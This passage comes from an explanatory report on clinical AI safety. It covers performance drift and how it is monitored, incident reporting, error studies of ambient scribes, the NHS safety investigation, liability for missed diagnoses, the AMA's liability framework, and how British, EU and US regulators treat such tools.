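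This answers the criticism of bad design, but it is harder to say how much the AI adds to the nurses' work. About 14 of the roughly 21 patients on the daily list were there because they met the ordinary rules. The model added about seven, and at its alert threshold only one in five high-risk patients went on to develop sepsis, so it may have given early warning of one or two real cases a day. That could be valuable, but the nurses' calls and follow-up might have produced much of the benefit with the rules alone. Duke's before-and-after design cannot separate the model's effect from the nurses'. A trial could separate them by giving relay nurses to every hospital and the model to a randomly chosen half.

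## Monitoring, incident reports and investigation after launch

A trial measures a tool for a few months, but a hospital may use it for years. Over that time, its performance can change as patients, data, clinical practice or software change, a process engineers call drift. Hospitals can look for drift by measuring results across many patients, but few seem to do this well. The alternative is to wait for staff to report problems one at a time, which misses much of the harm that AI can cause.

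### Why performance changes

A change in the mix of patients can make a tool less useful even when the model works as well as before. In the earlier worked example, about 34% of the sepsis model's alerts were correct when 6% of admissions had sepsis. If the hospital starts admitting many more people for routine surgery and the share of admissions with sepsis falls to 3%, only 20% of the alerts will be correct. Staff may then begin to ignore them.

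Changes in the data can be harder to see. *From Algorithm to Bedside* mentions changes in coding practice and laboratory equipment. Earlier sections gave an example of each: the rule that still searches for an old drug code, and the hospital that changed a blood test while introducing a warning system.

Changes in clinical practice can make a model less accurate. For example, a model may have learned that an order for a certain blood test is a bad sign, because doctors used to order it only when they were worried. If a new guideline leads them to order it for everyone with a fever, the model will flag patients they aren't worried about. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa et al., 2026) lists this kind of change, concept drift, separately from data drift, in which the inputs change but still mean the same thing. It also lists calibration decay, in which predicted risks stop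 matching actual outcomes, so that, for example, only 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill.

Vendors also change the software itself, and a hospital may have no way to know when they do. When researchers tested three commercial ambient scribes in 2026, none of the products provided a version number.

### When success looks like failure

A tool can also change the results that a hospital uses to judge it. Suppose 100 patients a year would have a cardiac arrest without a warning system, and a new tool flags 80 of them in advance. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent half of their arrests. The hospital now records 60 arrests, of which the tool flagged 40, so its measured sensitivity is 67%. The tool still flags 80% of the patients who would have had an arrest without treatment, but the 40 whose arrests staff prevented now count as false alarms.

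The hospital might wrongly switch the tool off. Retraining the model on these records could be worse, because it would learn that patients like the 40 are safe and might stop flagging them.

It helps to count all cardiac arrests and to record what staff did after each alert, since a "false" alert followed by urgent treatment is worth reviewing. A fall from 100 arrests to 60 suggests that the tool is working, although arrests could have fallen for another reason. The most reliable check is to hide the alerts for a random sample of patients and track their outcomes, but this is hard to justify once a hospital believes that the alerts save lives.

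### A control chart

A control chart plots a measure over time against a limit that chance alone would rarely cross. Take a sepsis model with a sensitivity of 80% at a hospital that confirms 30 cases a month. The model should catch about 24 of them, but the number will vary. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 30) = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points

A limit three standard errors below 80% is 58%, so the hospital investigates whenever the model catches 17 or fewer of the 30.

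Suppose a software update cuts the sensitivity to 65%. The model will catch 19 or 20 cases in a typical month, which does not cross the limit. The chance of catching 17 or fewer is about 22% in any month, so the hospital will take four to five months on average to notice. By then the model will have missed about 20 patients whom it would have caught before the update.

If ten such hospitals pool their results, they have 300 cases a month and a standard error of 2.3 points. Their limit is then 73%, and a model with a sensitivity of 65% will almost certainly fall below it in the first month.

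| Chart | Investigate if the model catches | Average time to notice the fall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, three standard errors | 17 or fewer of 30 | 4.5 months | One in about 27 years |
| One hospital, two standard errors | 19 or fewer of 30 | 2 months | One in about 3 years |
| Ten hospitals, three standard errors | 219 or fewer of 300 | 1 month | One in about 40 years |

The middle row looks like a good tradeoff for a single hospital, at least if it has only a few tools to watch. The hospital would notice problems more than twice as fast, with one unnecessary investigation every three years.

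Pooling works only when a fault affects all the hospitals. If sensitivity drops at just one of the ten, perhaps because its laboratory changed a test, the pooled figure falls to 78.5% and has only about a 1% chance of crossing the limit in a given month. Each hospital therefore needs its own chart as well. Hospitals that cannot share patient data could at least warn each other when their own charts raise an alarm. After a faulty update, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the ten would cross its own three-standard-error limit in the first month.

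Getting the 30 confirmed cases is the hard part. Somebody has to find the patients with sepsis whom the model missed. If doctors mostly diagnose patients it flagged, the missed ones aren't counted and the model's sensitivity looks higher than it is. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, raises as open questions how to audit a model when confirmed outcomes are late or few, and which measures should trigger action.

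*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends tracking accuracy, missing values and how often clinicians override the output. A hospital can count missing values, overrides and alerts every day without knowing patients' diagnoses, and would quickly spot a rule that had stopped firing or a data feed that had frozen. But it cannot tell from these counts whether the alerts are right.

### How many hospitals monitor their tools

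The evidence on monitoring is limited, but nearly all of it suggests gaps in oversight. About a quarter of US hospitals were using FDA-cleared AI for medical imaging in 2022, and few of them piloted and monitored it comprehensively, according to survey results in Pew's *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). According to a study described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, some large teaching hospitals let one person decide whether to adopt a model and have no consistent requirements for evaluating it.

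*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* looked back at how ready two NHS AI deployments had been at the start. Procurement and data protection were relatively complete, while local validation, monitoring plans and rules for when to stop were less so. Two deployments are too few to generalise from, but the difference makes sense because a hospital needs a contract to launch a tool but doesn't need a rule for when to stop using it.

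In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (2026), the doctor and health AI researcher Yusuf Yesil summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". This goes too far, because researchers may leave out arrangements that exist, and a hospital's IT staff can monitor a tool without a formal role for clinicians.

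Research on monitoring is scarce. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies of clinical AI after development. Only some of these followed a tool in live use, mostly in rich countries and often in radiology. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) also described the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse. *From Algorithm to Bedside* claims that most deployed tools are never systematically re-evaluated because such work is rarely funded and even more rarely required. It gives no count, but the explanation is convincing. Some places do require monitoring by law.

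Continuous monitoring is possible, though. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a health system that combined controlled experiments, clinician feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking for one tool inside its record system. The tool's developers knew of no earlier example that combined all four.

### Why AI-related harm is hard to report

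Without monitoring, a hospital depends on staff to recognise harm and report it. This is fairly easy when a machine burns a patient, although even the Therac-25 clinics took months to be sure of the cause. Harm from an AI prediction or note often looks like the illness itself or a human mistake. When a sepsis model fails to flag a patient who later dies, nobody notices that there should have been an alert. Even if a doctor does find out, a single miss is weak evidence that the model is unsafe.

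The person who notices the harm may also not know that AI was involved. A wrong dose in a clinic note could mislead a pharmacist months later, and the pharmacist would probably blame the doctor who signed the note. That doctor is best placed to report the software's error but would have to admit missing it. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, lists both a culture of blame and the poor recognition and reporting of harm among its top ten concerns for 2026, which are summarised in *AI use in diagnostic care*.

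In August 2026 ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The network has taken confidential reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about serious risks. According to ECRI, no central body in American healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

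ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures can't show how often AI errors cause harm, because they count people rather than outputs. The 35% who were unsure may be the most useful result, because it suggests that many people in charge of safety cannot tell whether their tools are making mistakes.

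Recall records have similar limits. A study in *JAMA Health Forum* looked for recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. The American Hospital Association's summary, *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, reports that 60 of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many faults were present from the start, although users may watch a new device more closely. The records don't show whether the other 890 devices are safe or have faults that nobody has noticed.

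Voluntary reports are better for discovering new kinds of fault than for measuring how common they are. One careful report of a wrong drug name could lead a vendor to fix it everywhere, but reports won't show that a model's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 65%, however many there are.

### Errors in ambient scribes

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. ECRI's respondents encountered scribes more often than any other AI tool. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that, with a scribe, doctors at a Dutch-speaking clinic made more eye contact with patients and spent about 30% less time on documentation per visit. But the scribe also turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun.

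Those errors are easy to spot, but *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports many that are not. The researchers ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes.

| What happened in the consultation | What the note recorded |
|---|---|
| A patient with chest pain answered the allergy question inaudibly | A definite allergy to aspirin |
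| The patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| The doctor advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day, half the dose |
| The doctor said on the telephone that an examination was not possible | A physical examination describing the rash |
| Staff still had to arrange a heart tracing | A heart tracing done in clinic that day |
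| The doctor changed a thumb splint to a wrist brace | The thumb splint applied |

Fox and colleagues had an AI model search the notes for errors, then had two models from different companies try to refute each error it reported. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in a real clinic would often supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates, the figure was 24.8%.

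Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard applied. When the researchers replaced the strict instructions with lenient ones, the share of suspected errors that one model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital should therefore compare two vendors' error rates only if both were measured the same way.

Two clinicians checked samples of the surviving errors and agreed that 32 of 33 were genuine. They also judged all 13 of the rejected errors in their samples to be genuine, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Either the strict standard discards many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a researcher asks them to check. Fox also works for Composo, which evaluates AI output, and so benefits if hospitals want more evaluation.

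A study of real visits found problems about as often, in 32% of drafts. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of its drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of the drafts left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% misused something said during the visit, for example by recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. In 5.3% of the drafts, physicians found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 notes contained such an error.

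AI scribes can look safer when errors are counted per sentence rather than per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences, in which 1.47% contained invented information. If such errors were spread randomly across sentences, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

### Relying on the signature

These figures don't show how many errors remain in the final record, because clinicians are supposed to read and correct every draft before signing it. The studies above did not measure how many errors clinicians catch in ordinary work. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that clinicians in one medical group considered their scribe safe as long as they examined every note. But they had audited their own notes, so the audit would miss any error they overlooked.

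Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a reader can see a false statement on the page but has to remember the consultation to notice that something is missing. A doctor who signs the day's notes in the evening has to recall 20 conversations, which may be harder the less the doctor has had to write down.

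One Davis physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words in drafts, and another changed 69.3%. Together, the physicians left 14.9% of drafts untouched, which is not alarming in itself, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. A change over time would be more informative. If the share of untouched drafts doubled while a separate audit found as many errors as before, physicians would probably be reading less carefully. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching this trend, which takes little extra work because the vendor already collects the data.

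Someone other than the signing clinician should do the separate audit, comparing notes with recordings. Physicians at Davis took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the rating form. Listening to a consultation takes far longer, so a hospital would have time to check only a small sample, perhaps 50 notes a month. That would catch common errors but would usually miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 notes.

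Past research gives hospitals little help with monitoring AI scribes after launch. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* points out that studies of scribes have focused on efficiency and clinicians' experience. One monitoring project covered 8,527 visits and measured documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate.

### The investigation in England

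England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients across the NHS, is now studying AI scribes. It announced the investigation on 6 August 2026, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS*. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, the investigation covers only acute hospital care for adults and will examine how scribes have contributed or may contribute to harm, what risks they pose, and how people locally and nationally understand who is accountable for the scribes' safety. Investigators will use a framework developed for AI systems in general.

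HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027, so there are no findings yet. It chose the topic because hospitals were adopting AI scribes quickly while national work focused on efficiency. It also saw signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents were too immature to be relied on to identify new risks.

HSSIB's finished investigation into electronic prescribing software shows how an investigation can identify organisational and regulatory problems rather than careless prescribers. It found no core national safety standards for designing or buying such software. It also found that nobody nationally oversaw or enforced compliance with the digital safety standards that the law already required, which presumably include DCB0129 and DCB0160. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* adds that lessons about the software often spread through informal networks,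 and that many hospital trusts lack the staff or skills to manage the risks.

### What a systems investigation asks

Suppose the invented aspirin allergy in the table had reached a real patient's record. A year later the patient has a heart attack, and the emergency doctor withholds aspirin because of the allergy. Investigators looking for someone to blame would quickly settle on the doctor who signed the false note. The hospital might then remind all its doctors to read their notes carefully, though they already knew they should.

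A systems investigation would include the signature but would continue in both directions from it:

| Question | What the answer might lead to |
|---|---|
| Why did the software record an allergy when it had no audible answer? | The vendor makes it mark the answer as unclear |
| How many notes was the doctor signing, and how long after the visits? | The clinic schedules time for checking |
| Could the emergency doctor see that software had drafted the entry? | The record labels unconfirmed allergies, and staff ask again |
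| Had other clinics met the same fault? | The vendor has to tell all its customers |
| Did anyone compare notes with recordings after launch? | A manager funds a monthly sample |
| Which version wrote the note, and does the recording still exist? | The hospital's contract requires both to be kept |

Whether the other questions can be answered could depend on the last one. Nobody can tell whether the patient mentioned an allergy without the recording, and the vendor cannot reliably reproduce the fault without the version number. At Veterans Affairs, faults were similarly hard to diagnose because logs were kept only for a short time.

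In *Systemic AI Safety*, the safety researcher Carl Macrae (2026) turns such concerns into questions for the whole health system: how will anyone know that AI has contributed to harm, who will hold the data needed to understand it, who has the expertise to investigate, and who will make sure that improvements happen? Hospitals would do well to answer the first two before launch, because they cannot later recover data that nobody kept.

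A systems investigation can let people off, because if everyone contributed to an accident, each organisation can wait for another to act. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) says that managing AI's safety "is not the responsibility of any one organisation", which is true, but a vendor could use it as an excuse. A good investigation avoids this by assigning each change to a named organisation, as in the table, which lists specific tasks for the vendor, the clinic and the hospital. It can also find individuals at fault. If the doctor had signed 200 notes in a minute, investigators should say so, and then ask why nobody noticed.

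The slowness of investigations is a more serious problem. HSSIB's report will appear about a year after the investigation began, and vendors may have updated their scribes many times by then. Its findings about staffing, procurement and accountability will probably stay relevant longer than its findings about any particular product. Hospitals will need faster ways to find faults in the software, such as a monthly audit whose results they share with other users of the same scribe.

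## Who is responsible when AI-assisted care causes harm

A safety investigation recommends changes, while other bodies decide who compensates the patient and whether a doctor may keep practising. These bodies apply different tests, so they can reach different conclusions about the same people. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" around clinical AI. Agyei means that hospitals and developers often leave it unclear who must validate, monitor and correct a tool, or fail to carry out the duties they have assigned, not that no law applies.

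### One missed cancer

Suppose a hospital requires its radiologists to read chest X-rays with an AI tool that marks suspicious spots. In March the vendor updates the software, and the tool starts to miss small tumours near the collarbone. Another hospital complains in April, but the vendor does not warn its other customers. In May a radiologist who has 90 seconds for each image sees no marks on a patient's X-ray and reports it as clear. A year later the patient has advanced lung cancer, and with hindsight the tumour is visible on the old image.

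Legal liability is the obligation to compensate the patient. In a negligence claim against the radiologist, the patient has to show that a reasonably competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, and that missing it caused the harm. If the cancer was already incurable in May, the patient may get little or nothing even if the radiologist was careless.

Doctors are professionally accountable to a licensing body, such as a state medical board in the United States or the General Medical Council in Britain, which considers whether they are fit to practise. One understandable miss would rarely lead to action, but a habit of signing reports without looking at the images could, even if no patient was harmed.

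Organisational responsibility covers the conditions that the hospital and the vendor created. The hospital made the tool compulsory, allowed 90 seconds per image and did not check the software after the update. The vendor did not disclose the complaint. A court might find only some of this negligent, but all of it needs fixing whether or not the patient sues.

Moral blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done. A radiologist who looked as carefully as the time allowed deserves little blame, and much less than a vendor manager who read the April complaint and decided not to warn anyone. But the patient will find the radiologist's name on the report and has probably never heard of the manager.

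### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who also studied the Sepsis Watch nurses, calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's 2019 article on the idea draws on two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude and stalled the aircraft, killing all 228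 people on board. The stall warning had stopped when the measured speed fell very low and came back when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

Elish argues that accounts of both accidents focused on human error and gave too little weight to how the system had limited what the humans could know and do. The official inquiries also criticised training and equipment, so her argument is strongest for press coverage and public memory.

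The idea applies well to doctors who sign AI-drafted notes, since they are formally responsible for every word but may not have chosen the software or the schedule. It applies even better to nurses and junior staff, who have less power to refuse a tool or demand time to check it.

Senior doctors are a weaker example. Many help choose the tools, and they can order another test or ignore their advice. Insurance or an employer usually pays any damages. The idea can also become an excuse, because even an overworked doctor controls some things, such as whether to open a note before signing it. Applying it fairly requires comparing the blame each person receives with the control that person had, which takes the kind of investigation described in the previous section.

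### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, similarly argues that doctors should not have to be the barrier between AI and patients when they have little control over how others build and deploy it (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework it published in late October 2026 gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm.

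The AMA followed this in November with a call for state and federal legislation (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The legislation would protect physicians from liability if a tool they used as intended injured a patient. It would require developers to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they had required a particular product.

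An earlier AMA policy, reported by MedTech Dive, sought to make developers liable for the errors of autonomous AI. The new proposal also covers tools whose advice a doctor is free to reject. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, where the physician may be unable to verify the inputs.

In the missed-cancer case, the hospital would be responsible because it made the tool compulsory, and the vendor would need insurance to pay its share. The radiologist's protection is less certain. Vendors can state that the intended use of their product includes a full check by a doctor, so a doctor who misses an error has arguably not used it as intended. The proposed protection would then fail in the cases it is meant for, unless legislators defined intended use by the time and information that doctors actually have.

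Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring, according to Bettelheim, because the inner workings of many systems make flaws hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each position would shift more of the work or risk to others. The hospitals have a good argument about faults in the code, but vendors could not do all the monitoring because only hospitals can see how many of their patients turned out to have cancer.

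### Contracts, insurance and evidence

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework also targets vendor indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. For example, a hospital might agree to pay the damages and legal costs if a patient sues the vendor.

Suppose a court awards the patient with the missed cancer $1 million and finds the vendor 60% responsible, the hospital 30% and the radiologist 10%. The contract between the hospital and the vendor can change who finally pays:

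| Contract | Vendor | Hospital | Radiologist's insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| The hospital indemnifies the vendor | $0 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| The hospital pays the patient the vendor's share, and can recover at most $100,000 of it | $100,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 |

The patient receives the same amount each time, if everyone can pay. But in the last two rows, the vendor avoids most or all of the cost of leaving the fault uncorrected, even though it could correct the fault for every customer. A clause like this can make sense for losses that the hospital causes, such as by using the tool on children when the vendor has tested it only on adults, but it makes little sense for losses caused by a faulty update.

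Licence terms can also affect whether the vendor is liable. Bettelheim cites an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In effect, the licence had shifted responsibility to doctors before any harm occurred.

Insurance may not cover harm caused by AI errors. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that insurance policies do not always mention AI. A doctor or hospital with such a policy may not learn whether it covers an AI error until somebody makes a claim.

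The patient also needs evidence, and the vendor holds most of it. According to Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School says patients may struggle to learn how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the outcome. He added that the defendants may blame one another. Michelle Mello of Stanford Law School, who wrote a report on the subject with Cohen and others, thinks the courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues. Both may be right, since a judge can apply a clear rule only if the patient can afford to sue and can obtain the records.

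### How liability may change doctors' decisions

Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with accepted practice. Legal scholars, including Cohen, argued in 2019 that this gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. If an AI recommends an unusual dose that would suit a particular patient, the doctor may reject it because the standard dose is easier to defend in court.

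Mock-jury experiments suggest this fear is exaggerated. In one published by Kevin Tobia and colleagues in 2021, about 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient then came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection.

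In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, participants considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. If an AI had found the brain bleed, 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%. In the brain-bleed version, participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew that the AI often raised false alarms.

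The risk of a lawsuit gives radiologists a reason to accept AI advice defensively. Suppose a tool marks 100 X-rays and five of the patients have cancer. Nobody is likely to notice when a radiologist correctly dismisses a mark, but if the patient turns out to have cancer, the patient's lawyer can show the mark to a jury. Ordering a CT scan for all 100 patients is safest for the radiologist, but 95 of them would not need one. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by recording how often the tool's marks are wrong.

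The AI also missed the cancer, so Bernstein's comparison suggests that a jury might be more sympathetic to the radiologist than if the tool had marked the tumour. That does not disprove Elish's theory, because the participants were judging only the radiologist and could not shift blame to a vendor.

Together, the experiments suggest that jurors are more likely to push doctors towards accepting AI advice than towards rejecting it. This would be a bad incentive because automation bias already leads doctors to accept wrong advice. However, the participants read short summaries and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, as real jurors would. The experiments also did not measure how doctors behave. The evidence is even less relevant in England, where judges decide negligence claims against doctors without a jury.

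### The law in late 2026

In the United States, patients mostly rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, which varies by state. According to Medical Economics (2025), physicians remain liable for their clinical judgement, while hospitals risk liability if they fail to validate and audit tools or train staff. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. The Alabama case shows that this is not yet a safe assumption in medicine.

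Manufacturers may also argue that federal authorisation protects them from state claims. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a Louisiana court considered whether the FDA's De Novo authorisation could block broad injury and product liability claims. The case did not directly involve AI, but Medical Economics notes that many AI devices reach the market by the same route.

In England and Wales, the main development is a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by the country's senior civil judge. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. SCL reports in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) that the taskforce concluded existing law can largely deal with such harm without a special liability regime for AI. The statement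 is not binding, but Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

An English hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence. An AI system has no legal personality and cannot be negligent, so a patient might have no claim on this basis if the software made the mistake and every human took reasonable care. A non-delegable duty could help in some cases, because an organisation with such a duty remains responsible for the care even if it hands the work to a contractor. The final legal statement on liability for AI harms says more about how these duties apply to AI than the draft did, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). It also considers whether failing to use AI could be negligent, as 5RB's *Liability for AI Harms Legal Statement published* notes.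 A hospital could eventually face legal risk for not using a tool that most others use.

People in healthcare are less satisfied with the law than the taskforce is. A national commission on regulating healthcare AI received 761 responses to its call for evidence. Browne Jacobson reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group considered the legal framework insufficient or saw significant gaps in it, though people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The two views are compatible, because existing principles may be able to settle every case even if doctors can't predict the outcome.

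The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to treat software, including AI, as a product. The revised directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares it with the English approach. Under the directive, an injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to escape this liability to the patient. Each country's own law still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals, and in 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove.

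Proving a defect may still be hard, because even a good model misses some tumours. The directive helps because courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In the missed-cancer case, the most useful evidence would probably be the April complaint and the test results for the March update, both of which the vendor holds.

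## How regulators and standards bodies divide the work of safety

Regulators try to prevent harm, mostly by checking products, while courts deal with it after it has happened. A manufacturer states what its device is for (the "intended use" or "intended purpose") and provides evidence that the device is safe and works for that use. For riskier devices, the regulator or an approved private body then decides whether the company may sell it. This process suits a hip implant, which does much the same thing in every hospital, better than an AI tool, whose effect depends on each hospital's staff, data and workflow.

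### What a product review cannot settle

The sepsis model in the earlier worked example flagged 142 of every 1,000 patients, 48 of them correctly. Suppose the hospital raises the alert threshold to reduce its nurses' workload, and the model now flags 89 patients, 42 of them correctly. Alerts fall by more than a third, but the model misses six more patients with sepsis.

In the example, staff acted on 60% of the alerts they saw. If the lighter load raises that share above about 69%, more patients will benefit than before; otherwise, fewer will. The manufacturer could not have determined this in its application, because it depends on how this hospital's nurses and doctors respond.

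ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, likewise argues that hospitals have to ask whether their own people are using a system safely.

Reviewing products centrally still makes sense, because a regulator can demand test data that a hospital could never obtain, and one review saves thousands of hospitals from repeating the work. But somebody also has to review how each hospital uses the product, and the law is often vague about who.

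### Tools that fall outside device law

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its maker's stated purpose, so some clinical AI falls outside device law even if its mistakes could be dangerous. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has confirmed that ambient scribes are not medical devices if their makers intend them only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the MHRA advises users of such scribes to consider carefully what they need for safe deployment. Yet some of the errors that the Davis physicians found in their scribe's drafts could have caused serious harm.

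Other tools are devices but get little scrutiny. In Britain, manufacturers of devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, generally declare their own compliance with the rules. Many AI products are in this class, which, according to HTN, limits understanding of their risks and benefits. The British classes come from an older EU directive. The EU has since put most software that informs diagnosis or treatment into higher classes, which require outside review.

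In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
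- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. For example, it said it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The agency still regards software for urgent decisions as a device, because a clinician may not have time to check the reasoning.

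The last condition is sensible in principle, but it relies on clinicians to check the software's recommendations. The physicians in the Lahore trials could have questioned every recommendation, but many still followed wrong ones. Under this test, software can avoid device regulation because a clinician can catch its errors, whether or not clinicians usually do.

### Britain's National Commission

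The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Its chair was Alastair Denniston, one of the authors of the Penda trial, and its deputy chair was Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner and England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main ones:

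- **Staged authorisation.** New models would start under close supervision, like learner drivers with L-plates, and earn fuller authorisation by performing well with real patients.
- **Monitoring throughout use.** Regulators would stop relying on a single approval and follow each device for its working life.
- **Public safety information.** Anyone could look up a particular AI device and see its safety record, including adverse incidents.
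- **Stronger powers.** The MHRA would be better able to act against unsafe products. HTN adds that this could include fines for manufacturers that break the law.

The Commission also wants the MHRA to give manufacturers guidance on human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment and with each other. HSSIB, the safety investigator now studying ambient scribes, welcomed the proposal and said the guidance should cover design, development and testing. Such guidance could have helped Google's team plan for the conditions in Thailand's clinics.

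Several recommendations concern hospitals. Contracts would state which risks the manufacturer and the hospital each control, so that front-line staff are not left with all the responsibility after launch. A "readiness toolbox" would help hospitals judge whether they can run a particular product safely. Hospitals that describe their own methods would gain access to a shared collection of other hospitals' methods. These ideas are closer to sociotechnical safety than anything in existing British device law, but the toolbox would not solve staff shortages.

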